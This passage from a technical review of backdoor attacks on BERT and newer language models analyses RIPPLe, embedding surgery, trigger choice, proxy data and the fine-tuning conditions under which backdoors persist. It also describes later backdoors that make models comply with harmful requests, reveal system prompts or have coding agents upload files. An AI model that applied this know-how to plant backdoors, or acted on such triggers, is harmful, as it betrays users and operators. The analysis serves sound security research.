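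The objective is exactly 0 at both (0, 2) and (1, 1), because the inner product is zero at (1, 1) as well. When the full gradient leads to (0, 2), it does so because the penalty changes the path that training takes. In this example, the penalty pushes a back towards zero only if λ is greater than 1. With λ = 0.5 and small steps, the weights end near (0.76, 1.24), and complete fine-tuning then raises L_P to about 0.29, which is better than ½ but still well above 0.

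The shortcut fails in the same way for any quadratic L_P with a whole set of equally good minima. L_P is flat along the directions that lead from one minimum to another, so plain gradient descent never moves the parameters along them. The term H_P ∇L_FT has no component in those directions either. If training runs until it reaches a minimum, the simplified penalty therefore leads to the same one as no penalty.

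BERT's losses are not quadratic. Their curvature changes as the parameters move, so H_P ∇L_FT can change both the path the parameters take and where they end up. Training also stops short of an exact minimum, and Adam's rescaling can move the parameters in directions that plain gradient descent would not. The example shows what the simplification can lose, but preliminary experiments by Kurita and colleagues found no such loss in BERT.

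### Embedding surgery

RIPPLe adjusts all of the model's parameters and makes no special use of the trigger's embedding. But the victim's training is least likely to change the embeddings of rare words, so Kurita and colleagues add a second, three-step technique called embedding surgery, which gives the trigger words a favourable embedding before the poisoning starts.

First, they look for words that indicate the target class. They train a logistic regression classifier on word counts, ignoring word order. This simple classifier learns a weight w for each word, which is large and positive if the word points to the target class. They then compute a score,

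score = w / log(N / (1 + f)),

where f is the word's frequency in the training data and N is, for this formula, the number of documents. The denominator is small for common words, so dividing by it favours them. Suppose there are 10,000 reviews. A word with f = 999 and a weight of 1.5 scores 1.5 / log 10, or about 0.65 with natural logarithms. A word with f = 9 and a weight of 3 scores 3 / log 1,000, or about 0.43. The more common word wins with half the weight. The reason for the correction is domain shift: Kurita and colleagues conjecture that frequent words are more likely to carry the same meaning in the victim's dataset as in the attacker's.

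Second, they fine-tune a separate copy of the model on clean data and average its embeddings of the ten highest-scoring words. They reason that any one word's embedding encodes much besides sentiment, and that an average is more likely to point in a direction that represents the target class itself.

Third, they replace the embedding of every trigger word with this average, so the model now represents "cf" as an average of positive words. RIPPLe training then starts from these altered parameters. Embedding surgery combined with RIPPLe is called RIPPLES, with a capital S for surgery.

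The selected words suggest that the frequency correction works unevenly. For IMDb they include "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", which would be praise anywhere, but also "7", presumably from numerical ratings. The Yelp list begins with "delicious". For Enron, where the target class is legitimate email, the list includes "vince", "louise" and "2001". For Lingspam it includes "language", "linguistics" and several punctuation marks. Words like these identify the mailboxes or mailing list the messages came from. If the victim then trains the model on Enron emails, it is unlikely to associate an average of the Lingspam words with "not spam".

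In the two-parameter example, b represents the trigger's embedding, since fine-tuning never changes it. Surgery corresponds to starting with a larger b. If the attacker starts at (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 0) and minimises L_P without any penalty, the weights end at (0.25, 1.75), and fine-tuning raises L_P only to about 0.03. The attacker's training has less left to change, so it puts less of the backdoor in a, where the victim's fine-tuning can undo it.

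### Testing the parts separately

At the victim's default settings on SST-2, nearly every variant reached a label flip rate of about 100%, which leaves no room for comparison. Kurita and colleagues therefore tested the components against a harsher victim, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 8. These are the results when the attacker had the full dataset:

| What the attacker did | Label flip rate | Clean accuracy |
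|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (unpoisoned BERT) | 6.3% | 90.9% |
| BadNet baseline | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| RIPPLe | 50.5% | 90.2% |
| Surgery alone | 38.6% | 91.6% |
| Surgery, then BadNet training | 50.7% | 89.2% |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe (RIPPLES) | 63.1% | 90.7% |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9% | 91.3% |

Replacing five embeddings, without any poisoned training, did about as well as the BadNet baseline and did not reduce clean accuracy. Adding this embedding surgery before BadNet training raised the label flip rate by 11.2 points, and adding it before RIPPLe raised the rate by 12.6. Switching from BadNet to RIPPLe raised the rate by 11.0 points without surgery and 12.4 with it. Kurita and colleagues call surgery and RIPPLe complementary, and in this setting their benefits are roughly additive.

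It is less certain that the penalty caused the difference of 11 or 12 points. The paper's list of settings gives 5,000 training steps for RIPPLe and RIPPLES but only 1,250 for BadNet, although the accompanying text mentions a limit of 5,000 for BadNet. Kurita and colleagues restricted BadNet's training because more of it reduced clean accuracy on IMDb too much, which is a point in favour of the penalty. But if the list is right, the methods differ in length of training as well as objective. An experiment with equal numbers of steps and λ set to zero would separate the two effects.

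The results with proxy data are also less regular. With surgery, replacing BadNet training with RIPPLe raised the label flip rate from 29.0% to 52.8% when the proxy was IMDb, and from 37.6% to 50.0% when it was Yelp. With Amazon reviews, the rate fell slightly, from 57.2% to 55.8%. Amazon is therefore an exception, among the paper's four cases, to its general statement that surgery makes BadNet more resilient but not as resilient as RIPPLES. Each figure is a single result with no measure of variation between runs, so the small Amazon difference means little.

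The order of the steps made a larger difference. Surgery before RIPPLe gave 63.1%, surgery afterwards gave 34.9%, and RIPPLe without surgery gave 50.5%. Late surgery thus made the existing backdoor less durable, probably because RIPPLe adjusts the trigger embeddings and the layers above them together. Overwriting the embeddings leaves those layers fitted to vectors that no longer exist. Kurita and colleagues conclude that surgery is useful as an initialisation, which directs RIPPLe towards an effective set of poisoned weights.

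Doing surgery after RIPPLe seems to undo most of RIPPLe's work, since the average result over four cases was almost the same as for surgery alone (33.5% against 33.4%). With the full dataset, surgery after RIPPLe did slightly worse than surgery alone. With the proxies, it did worse for IMDb (25.7% against 30.1%) but better for Yelp (38.0% against 32.0%) and Amazon (35.3% against 32.7%). Similarly, in the two-parameter example, if the attacker trains to (1, 1) and only then sets b to 1.5, fine-tuning takes the weights to (0, 1.5), where surgery without any training would also have left them.

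## How well did the attack work on sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers?

Kurita and colleagues tried three attacks on BERT: the BadNet baseline, RIPPLe, and RIPPLES, which is RIPPLe preceded by embedding surgery. When the attacker had the victim's own dataset, all three flipped the classifier's label for nearly every negative film review and offensive post. On spam, only one attack got messages past the filter while leaving the filter usable, and it succeeded with 57.8% of spam messages.

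### How the experiments worked

The victim fine-tunes BERT-base on one of three public datasets: SST-2 film reviews, labelled positive or negative; OffensEval social media posts, labelled offensive or not offensive; or Enron emails, labelled spam or legitimate. The attacker's target class is "positive" for the reviews, "not offensive" for the posts and "legitimate" for the emails. With the posts and emails, the attacker's aim is to get past a filter.

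For all three tasks, the victim makes three passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32. BERT's developers used the same settings for SST-2, except that Kurita and colleagues made the learning rate decline steadily during training, which made the results on OffensEval more stable.

Kurita and colleagues measured the label flip rate (LFR) on the development set, which the victim does not train on, by inserting triggers drawn at random from the five rare words, such as "cf". They inserted roughly one trigger for every eleven words, which meant one in each SST-2 sentence (about 11 words on average), three in each OffensEval post (32 words) and thirty in each Enron text (328 words). A stray "cf" in a film review could pass for a typing error, but thirty such words in an email would look odd to a human reader. They point out that each Enron text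 is a chain of several emails, so each email contains far fewer.

These are the results when the attacker had the victim's full dataset. Clean performance is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxicity and spam.

| Task | Attack | Label flip rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | None (unpoisoned BERT) | 4.2% | 92.9 |
| | BadNet baseline | 100% | 91.5 |
| | RIPPLe | 100% | 93.1 |
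| | RIPPLES | 100% | 92.3 |
| Toxicity (OffensEval) | None | 7.3% | 80.2 |
| | BadNet baseline | 99.2% | 78.3 |
| | RIPPLe | 100% | 79.3 |
| | RIPPLES | 100% | 79.3 |
| Spam (Enron) | None | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| | BadNet baseline | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| | RIPPLe | 0.4% | 98.8 |
| | RIPPLES | 57.8% | 98.8 |

The sentiment and toxicity results show that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning almost intact. Every attack succeeded at or near the maximum rate, so the results are little help in judging whether RIPPLe makes backdoors survive better than the baseline, BadNet, does. The methods differ only in clean performance, where RIPPLe beats BadNet by 1.6 points on sentiment and 1.0 on toxicity. Kurita and colleagues take this as evidence that RIPPLe's penalty keeps poisoning and fine-tuning from interfering with each other, and they extend the claim to all their tasks. But with one of the proxy datasets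 for toxicity, BadNet had the best clean score of the three methods. The differences are also small. SST-2's development set has 872 sentences, so 1.6 points is 14 sentences, and the sampling error for an accuracy of 92% is about 0.9 points.

### A spam filter that lets everything through

BadNet's macro F1 of 41.0 on spam shows that the model had stopped working as a filter, so its 97.1% should not count as the best result for that task.

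Consider a model that calls every message legitimate. It catches no spam, so its F1 for spam is 0. If a share p of the messages really is legitimate, then its F1 for legitimate mail is 2p/(1 + p), and the average of the two is

macro F1 = p/(1 + p).

A filter that labels every message legitimate would score 33% if half of the messages are legitimate, and 41% if about 70% are. If the test set was balanced, a score of 41% would fit a filter that catches about 7% of the spam and makes no other mistakes. In either case, the model lets nearly all spam through, with or without a trigger. When the attacker had to use a different spam collection as a proxy, BadNet again scored 41.0, with an LFR of 97.3%, which also suggests that the model gives nearly every message the same label.

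The LFR cannot reveal this failure because it counts only triggered texts. The 0.4% for unpoisoned BERT doesn't reveal it either, because it comes from a different model. Comparing the poisoned model's answers to the same spam with and without triggers would be more informative. A victim would notice the problem at once, so BadNet fails the attacker's requirement that the model perform well on clean text.

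RIPPLES flips 57.8% of the spam messages and lowers macro F1 by only 0.2 points. The attacker has far less control here than over reviews, where success is nearly certain, but a bulk spammer would still gain a great deal from a filter that passes more than half of their spam instead of 0.4%. RIPPLe without surgery has the same LFR as the unpoisoned model.

Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to attack because it is so easy to recognise. The spam in Enron repeatedly mentions drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, and a trigger has to outweigh all those cues. This explanation is plausible and fits the unpoisoned model's macro F1 of 99.0. But the Enron texts are also about thirty times as long as those in SST-2, and the attacker used a much smaller λ for this task. An experiment could separate these causes by varying the number of triggers in emails of similar length and comparing blatant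 spam with subtler spam.

### Company names and trigger positions

Kurita and colleagues used five company names (Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia) as triggers on SST-2. RIPPLES worked as well as it did with the rare words, with an LFR of 100% and clean accuracy of 92%. They conclude that an attacker could tie arbitrary nouns to a class, including the names of politicians and celebrities, but the experiment supports this only for names that rarely appear in the victim's data.

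They also tested whether the trigger's position in the sentence matters. They poisoned the model five times with different random seeds, inserting the trigger at different random positions, and every run had an LFR of 100%. So at the default settings, an attacker can put the word anywhere. But because every run reached 100%, the test could not detect smaller effects of position, which might appear once fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor.

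The same five runs are the paper's only direct evidence on variation between seeds. Clean accuracy was 92.3% with a standard deviation below 0.01%. Each of the 872 sentences accounts for 0.11 percentage points, so a deviation that small would mean all five models got the same number of sentences right. That would be surprising if the models were poisoned and fine-tuned independently, so the seeds may have changed little besides the trigger positions. The other results may not be equally stable.

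### What a persistence test has to measure

A high LFR after fine-tuning shows that the trigger works on the victim's model. To find out what fine-tuning did to the backdoor, researchers also need the LFR at release. For example, RIPPLe's LFR on spam was 0.4% after fine-tuning, which could mean either that the attacker failed to plant the backdoor or that the victim's training erased it.

The unpoisoned control should go through the same fine-tuning and be tested with the same triggers, since adding a trigger can change a classifier's answer without any backdoor. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, tested four kinds of trigger, including inserted words, inserted sentences and rewritten syntax. When they poisoned none of the training data, attack success rates (ASRs) were still around 20%. They also measured how much of a text's meaning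 survives adding the trigger, using a similarity score with a maximum of 100. RIPPLES, which inserts rare words, scored 93, while TrojanLM, which hides its trigger words in a sentence written by a language model, scored 7. When a TrojanLM trigger changes a classifier's answer on a review, the cause may therefore be the change in the review's meaning.

The control can matter even more with generative models. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on such models, reports every ASR with and without the trigger. One of its tests uses a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. Averaged over five attacks, the poisoned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 88.9% of triggered requests, but the unpoisoned model complied with 83.2% of the same triggered requests. The nearly identical 89.8% for Llama-2-13B-Chat is much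 stronger evidence that the attacks worked, because the unpoisoned model complied with only 15.8%.

The attack's success also depends on the number of triggers and the length of the text. Cui, Yuan and colleagues downloaded two publicly released versions of BERT, NeuBA and POR, that had been poisoned without a particular task in mind. They fine-tuned both on four tasks and inserted one trigger per text. The ASRs were 73.4% for NeuBA and 69.0% for POR on SST-2, but 1.0% and 0.2% on Lingspam, whose messages average 695 words. With three triggers per text, POR's ASR on Lingspam rose to 17.5%, while NeuBA's was below 1%. One trigger in 695 words is a far weaker signal than one in 19, the average length in their version of SST-2, so using the same number of triggers on every task means that trigger density varies between tasks. Kurita and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the number of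 triggers with text length.

The success of NeuBA and POR varied so much between runs that Cui, Yuan and colleagues averaged five runs. They also averaged over all triggers, whereas the original NeuBA results were for the best-performing ones. The average gives a better idea of what an attacker can expect, unless they can tell which trigger will work best without testing the victim's finished model.

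### The persistence ratio

Some researchers measure persistence by dividing the ASR after fine-tuning by the ASR before it. A backdoor whose ASR falls from 100% to 70% has a persistence ratio of 70%. This ratio is useful for comparing attacks that start with similar ASRs. But an attack that works on only 10% of inputs both before and after fine-tuning has a ratio of 100%.

In their experiments on generative models, Cui, Han and colleagues divide an attack's success rate (ASR) after the victim's fine-tuning by its ASR at release, so a weak attack can score as well as a strong one. One baseline, BadEdit, uses only 15 examples and changes a few of a model's parameters directly instead of training on a poisoned dataset. On the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, BadEdit's ASR was 53% at release and 54% after the victim had fine-tuned on clean SST-2. The exact ratio is 101.9%, which the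 paper reports as 100%. The paper's own attack has the same score, with an ASR of 100% both before and after fine-tuning.

It is doubtful whether BadEdit planted a working backdoor there. In sentiment tests, it usually aims to make the model give one particular label of the two. If the ASR counts all reviews, including those already in the target class, an unpoisoned model will score about 50%. In *BackdoorLLM*, unpoisoned models had ASRs of 51% to 57% on sentiment classification with the trigger present. Cui, Han and colleagues do not report an ASR for the unpoisoned Qwen model. If it was near 50%, the attack had almost no effect to begin with, and the ratio of 100% means only that this tiny effect persisted.

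Subtracting the control's rate from both success rates would fix the ratio's definition, but the result would still be unreliable. With a control of 50%, BadEdit's corrected ratio would be (54 − 50)/(53 − 50), or 133%. All the ASRs in the paper are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers tested about 100 inputs. With that few inputs, one different answer at release could have changed the corrected ratio from 133% to 100% or 200%. Reporting the two success rates and the control's rate is more informative than reporting any ratio of them.

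### Re-testing RIPPLES on BERT

Cui, Yuan and colleagues built a toolkit, OpenBackdoor, and used it to run RIPPLES and other published attacks on BERT under the same conditions. One of these was Yang and colleagues' embedding poisoning, which changes only the trigger word's embedding. In most of the tests, the attacker poisoned a model with one dataset and the victim then fine-tuned it on another dataset for the same kind of task. HSOL is a collection of hateful and offensive tweets.

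| Attacker's data | Victim's data | ASR of RIPPLES | ASR of embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | No fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 16.8% | 20.2% |
| HSOL | No fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| OffensEval | HSOL | 3.9% | 100% |
| HSOL | OffensEval | 100% | 100% |

The second row agrees with the original work, in which RIPPLES also reached 100% when the attacker used IMDb and the victim used SST-2. However, this test is somewhat easier for the attacker because the toolkit's version of SST-2 has only 6,920 training sentences, so each pass through the data updates the model far fewer times. The version Kurita and colleagues used has about 60,000.

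In the opposite direction, from SST-2 to IMDb, the backdoor mostly disappeared. Cui, Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most backdoors planted with a smaller one, and they call it an effective defence against attacks with single-word triggers. IMDb has 22,500 training reviews with an average of 232 words, so the victim's model trains for longer and the trigger is a smaller part of each test input. The experiment changes both at once, so it doesn't show which one weakened the attack.

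Cui, Yuan and colleagues' toxicity results don't fit the conclusion about size. OffensEval has about twice as many training examples as HSOL, and its texts are longer, yet both attacks in the table kept a 100% success rate when the victim fine-tuned on it. When the victim fine-tuned on HSOL, RIPPLES failed but embedding poisoning still succeeded every time. So neither dataset size nor text length can explain that failure. RIPPLES changes the whole model and starts from embeddings of words typical of the attacker's dataset. Either might make it more sensitive to the pairing of datasets, but nobody has tested this. The failure could also have been an unlucky run.

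The re-test results also conflict with the earlier evidence on embedding poisoning. Yang and colleagues had found success rates of at least 98.3% for all four pairings of SST-2 and IMDb, but the toolkit re-test found 20.2% for SST-2 to IMDb. Differences in the number of triggers per review or in the version of SST-2 might explain the gap. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is a reliable basis for predicting how well a backdoor planted with short texts will work after training on long ones.

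### Newer and larger models

Kurita and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment on XLNet, another language model from 2019, with similar results. With default settings and full data knowledge, the LFR was 97.0% for BadNet, 99.1% for RIPPLe and 100% for RIPPLES, compared with 6.5% for an unpoisoned XLNet. All three poisoned models had clean accuracy within half a point of the unpoisoned model's. There is no comparable check of RIPPLe on generative models. *BackdoorLLM* does not include it among its eight attacks, nor do Cui, Han and colleagues include it among their baselines.

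They did include BadNet, and it did much worse than on BERT. They trained the model to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" to reviews that contained the trigger, and the victim then fine-tuned on clean SST-2:

| Model | BadNet's ASR at release | BadNet's ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 87% | 4% |

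The low numbers here are easier to interpret than BadEdit's. A normal model has no reason to refuse to classify a film review, so the chance rate is presumably close to zero. The near-perfect survival of the simplest attack on BERT therefore does not carry over to these models. The models may not be the reason, since the attacker's output is a whole sentence instead of a label, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the backdoor was already weak before the victim began fine-tuning.

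Li, Huang and colleagues found that direct editing of the weights also worked less well on newer models. When they asked for a sentiment label without giving examples, BadEdit's ASR on SST-2 was 99.5% for GPT-2, 88.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 60.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even without the trigger, the poisoned Llama 3 gave the target label to 48.1% of inputs. They attribute the decline to larger models having more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the few that matter. But size can't fully explain the differences between models, because they got 98.2% with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while Cui, Han and colleagues got 49% with a Llama 3.2 model of nearly the same size. These rates are from before any fine-tuning by a victim, so they don't show how long the backdoor lasts.

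The benchmark contains one test of whether backdoors persist, using fine-tuning as a defence. The researchers had planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on poisoned examples. For backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 84.1% to 38.0%. A backdoor's initial ASR predicted its persistence poorly. One triggered by a single word fell from 94.5% to 70.1%, while one triggered by a topic fell from 99.0% to 11.2%.

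Fine-tuning appears to have had almost no effect on backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The paper's comparison of defences reports an average attack success rate of 96.1% before fine-tuning and 83.8% after. But its five "before" figures are identical to those for sentiment classification, apparently because of a copying error, and the harmful-request results elsewhere in the paper average 84.2%. If 84.2% is the correct starting figure, the rate fell by less than half a percentage point. This may not show that the backdoor survived, because Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. The model might then comply with harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger. The comparison can't settle this because it doesn't report how often the model complied with untriggered requests.

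*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input rather than by any word in it, and that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the ASR fell to about 40%. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean starting point. As with BERT in 2020, a victim who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

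Some of the newest experiments also have better controls. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker poisons 0.1% of the pretraining data for models that write shell commands. The models are then trained further in three stages, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the poisoned models with and without the trigger, and also gave the triggered prompts to unpoisoned models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the unpoisoned models never produced it. With these controls, any success on triggered prompts can clearly be attributed to the backdoor, unlike a 54% success rate at choosing between two labels.

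*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also defines success strictly. Its backdoor makes a coding agent upload a file, and a response counts only if it contains a real tool call with the specified command, file and destination. The researchers kept fine-tuning a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on clean examples, using the learning rate (0.00005) and batch size (8) that had weakened the backdoors in BERT. They repeatedly tested it on the same 100 triggered inputs and their 100 clean counterparts. More training lowered the success rate further but did not eliminate the backdoor, and the model never attempted the upload on a clean input.

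## How much must the attacker know about the victim's data and training settings?

RIPPLe's penalty uses the gradient of the victim's loss, which an attacker can compute exactly only with the victim's dataset. Most attackers would have less information. Researchers have tested attackers whose knowledge ranges from the exact dataset to nothing about the task, and nearly all of them must also guess the victim's learning rate.

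### What the attacker has in different papers

Kurita and colleagues test full data knowledge, where the attacker has the victim's dataset, and domain shift, where the attacker has only a proxy dataset. The attacker does not know the victim's learning rate or optimiser in either setting, although the attacker in the experiments poisons with the victim's default learning rate and batch size.

Other papers use these terms differently. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), full data knowledge also includes the training procedure, which an attacker might know if the victim outsourced the training. The paper's "full task knowledge" setting, in which the attacker knows the task and has a proxy dataset, is the same as domain shift.

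Cui, Han and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot anticipate the victim's fine-tuning, but their attacker uses SST-2, the same dataset the victim uses in the first round of fine-tuning. The attacker therefore has full knowledge of the data for that round and lacks it only for later rounds.

The coding-agent experiments in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* separate the two parties' data more strictly. The attacker knows the kind of task and the software that runs the agent, but has none of the developer's training examples. The two sides never use the same problem, though their problems may come from the same code repository. Because both draw from SWE-smith, a collection of software-engineering problems, the attacker's data are still a very good proxy for the developer's.

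One version of Yang and colleagues' embedding attack uses no task data. The attacker takes 20,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, inserts the trigger word into each, and adjusts that word's embedding until the classifier gives every passage the target label. The attacker doesn't have to label the passages by hand because they all get the same label. The attack success rate was 100% on SST-2, 98.6% on IMDb and 99.9% on Amazon reviews, and clean accuracy did not change. BadNet training on the same Wikipedia text reduced clean accuracy to 62.4% on SST-2 and 50.1% on IMDb.

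However, Yang and colleagues tried this data-free version only on finished classifiers that nobody fine-tuned afterwards. Whenever they tested whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning, the attacker had either the victim's dataset or a proxy for it. The data-free attacker also needs a model that already performs the task, so someone must have had task data, even if the attacker did not.

The least informed attackers do not know what the victim will use the model for. *BadPre* (2021) assumes this, and so does NeuBA, one of the two ready-made poisoned models whose attacks worked well on SST-2 but hardly at all on Lingspam. As the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) explains, NeuBA's attacker trains the model to produce a fixed output vector whenever the trigger is present. The victim's classifier will assign some label to that vector, and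 the attacker finds out which by submitting a few triggered inputs. The attacker therefore needs no knowledge in advance but does need access to the finished system. *LMSanitator* (2023) explicitly assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's data or classifier but can query the victim's system.

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) claims that earlier attacks of this kind either fade after fine-tuning or are not fully independent of the task, and that its own method, TransTroj, is the first to avoid both problems. Papers define "task-agnostic" differently, which affects how such claims compare. The 2023 survey counts domain shift as a form of task-agnostic attack, while *SynGhost* (2024) treats the two as separate categories.

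A backdoor can also partly survive a change of task without special preparation, as in *MetaBackdoor*, where the attacker used programming instructions and the victim used news articles.

### Poisoning with a proxy dataset

Kurita and colleagues tested six proxies, with the victim using the default settings. Each cell shows the label flip rate (LFR), with clean performance in brackets.

| Victim's data | Attacker's proxy | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
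|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.5% (83.1) | 99.8% (92.7) | 100% (92.2) |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 100% (90.8) | 100% (92.4) | 100% (92.3) |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 100% (91.4) | 100% (92.2) | 100% (92.4) |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 74.2% (81.2) | 80.4% (79.4) | 96.7% (80.7) |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 79.5% (77.3) | 87.1% (79.7) | 100% (80.9) |
| Enron | Lingspam | 97.3% (41.0) | 24.5% (68.1) | 60.5% (68.8) |

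For sentiment, a proxy was as good as the real dataset in eight of the nine cases. The exception was BadNet with IMDb, which reached an LFR of only 14.5%. RIPPLe reached 99.8% with the same data, which is the paper's most striking evidence for RIPPLe's penalty. BadNet's 14.5% may not reflect a working backdoor. Its model misclassified 16.9% of clean sentences, and about half of the test sentences are negative, so ordinary mistakes alone could produce an LFR of that size.

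IMDb is probably not a bad proxy for BadNet in general, though. It worked well for Yang and colleagues, and when Kurita and colleagues repeated the experiment on XLNet, BadNet's LFR with IMDb was 94.9%. On XLNet, BadNet did poorly with Yelp instead, reaching 50.5% compared with RIPPLe's 97.2%. So RIPPLe's penalty seems to protect the attacker against an occasional bad result, but it's hard to predict which proxy will produce one.

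For toxicity, the attacker loses more by not having the victim's data. With the real dataset, all three methods flip at least 99% of offensive posts. With a proxy dataset, only RIPPLES comes close to that. In this setting, adding the penalty raises the LFR by 6 to 8 points, and adding embedding surgery as well raises it by another 13 to 16.

The spam attack fails when the attacker has only a proxy dataset. RIPPLES flips 60.5% of spam messages, slightly more than with the victim's own data, but macro F1 falls from 98.8 to 68.8. A victim who could get 99.0 from a clean checkpoint would not keep such a filter. It is also unclear how many of the flips the trigger causes. If half of the messages are spam and the filter's only mistakes are missed spam, a macro F1 of 68.8 means that it misses about 57% of spam without any trigger, so the trigger adds very little. But RIPPLe's filter has nearly the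 same F1 and flips only 24.5% of spam, so its mistakes can't all be missed spam, and those of RIPPLES may not be either.

Even this result depends partly on the victim's data, because the only λ that Kurita and colleagues list for spam is one they tuned on Enron emails. An attacker with only Lingspam could not have tuned λ that way.

### What makes a proxy good or bad

Whether two datasets share a subject matters less than whether their labels mean the same thing. IMDb and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, yet reviews of restaurants and products, whose sentiment labels have the same meaning, worked at least as well. The meaning of "not spam" varies more between datasets. In Lingspam it covers messages from a mailing list for linguists, and in Enron it covers an energy company's correspondence, so a model that has learned one has learned little about the other.

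Yang and colleagues give a clearer example of mismatched labels. They poisoned a finished classifier for QNLI, the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, with data from QQP, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same. Ordinary BadNet training gave the trigger a 100% success rate but reduced clean accuracy from 91.6% to 48.2%. Changing only the trigger's embedding also gave a 100% success rate and left accuracy at 91.6%, because no clean input contains the trigger. Nobody fine-tuned these models afterwards, and the victim's training might have repaired some of the damage from BadNet.

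The length of the proxy's texts also matters. When Yang and colleagues optimised an embedding on short SST-2 sentences, it flipped 73.1% of the Amazon reviews, which average 78 words. One optimised on the much longer IMDb reviews flipped 99.98%. They also varied the length of their Wikipedia passages from 5 to 300 words. Passages under 50 words were enough for SST-2 but not for IMDb or Amazon. An attacker who doesn't know how long the victim's texts will be can use long proxy texts.

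Weaker evidence suggests that the type of text matters. OffensEval consists of tweets, and using the Twitter dataset as a proxy for it gave an LFR 3 to 7 points higher than using Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia discussion comments. This held for all three methods, but the results come from single runs. In later work, where the attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning in advance, a generic dataset did best, so closeness to the victim's data is evidently not the only factor.

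### The victim's learning rate

Kurita and colleagues changed the victim's settings one at a time, using RIPPLES on SST-2 with full data knowledge. The LFR was 100% at the default settings.

| Change to the victim's training | Label flip rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight decay of 0.00001 | 100% | 91.3% |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |
| Batches of 8 instead of 32 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
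| Learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002 | 65.0% | 90.1% |

Only the learning rate made a real difference, but two of the other tests, weight decay and SGD, were mild. A weight decay of 0.00001 hardly shrinks the parameters. The paper lists no separate learning rate for SGD. At 0.00002, SGD would probably move the parameters much less than Adam, which rescales its steps. The poisoned model could already classify reviews before the victim began fine-tuning, so good accuracy afterwards doesn't prove that SGD changed it much.

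The size of each step seems to matter more than the total amount of training. Smaller batches quadrupled the number of steps and therefore the sum of their learning rates, but the backdoor survived. Raising the learning rate increased that sum by only two and a half times, yet about a third of the flips disappeared. This fits the expansion of L_P, where the second-order damage from curvature grows with the square of the learning rate, though smaller batches also make the gradients noisier.

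Kurita and colleagues then repeated the proxy experiments with both the higher learning rate and batches of 8. An unpoisoned model had an LFR of 6.3% on SST-2 and 13.9% on OffensEval under these settings.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |
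| OffensEval | OffensEval | 56.7% | 64.2% | 100% |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 57.1% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 49.6% | 66.7% | 91.3% |

With Yelp and Amazon as proxies, RIPPLe without surgery did worse than BadNet, so the penalty alone did not help in those cases. This doesn't show that the penalty did harm, because both methods may have left little or no backdoor. BadNet's models classified only 87.0% and 82.3% of clean sentences correctly, and RIPPLe's classified 91.3% and 90.4% correctly, so ordinary mistakes could account for all four flip rates.

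The OffensEval backdoors withstood the harsher settings better. A likely reason is that OffensEval has only about 13,000 training posts, so three passes through it take far fewer steps than three passes through SST-2.

Knowing the victim's learning rate apparently helps this attacker little. When Kurita and colleagues poisoned at the victim's rate of 0.00005, the LFR of RIPPLES on SST-2 went from 63.1% to 60.2% with full data knowledge, from 50.0% to 53.1% with Yelp, and from 55.8% to 56.7% with Amazon. Clean accuracy was two or three points lower, and with IMDb the poisoning diverged and left a classifier no better than chance.

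### A high learning rate as a defence

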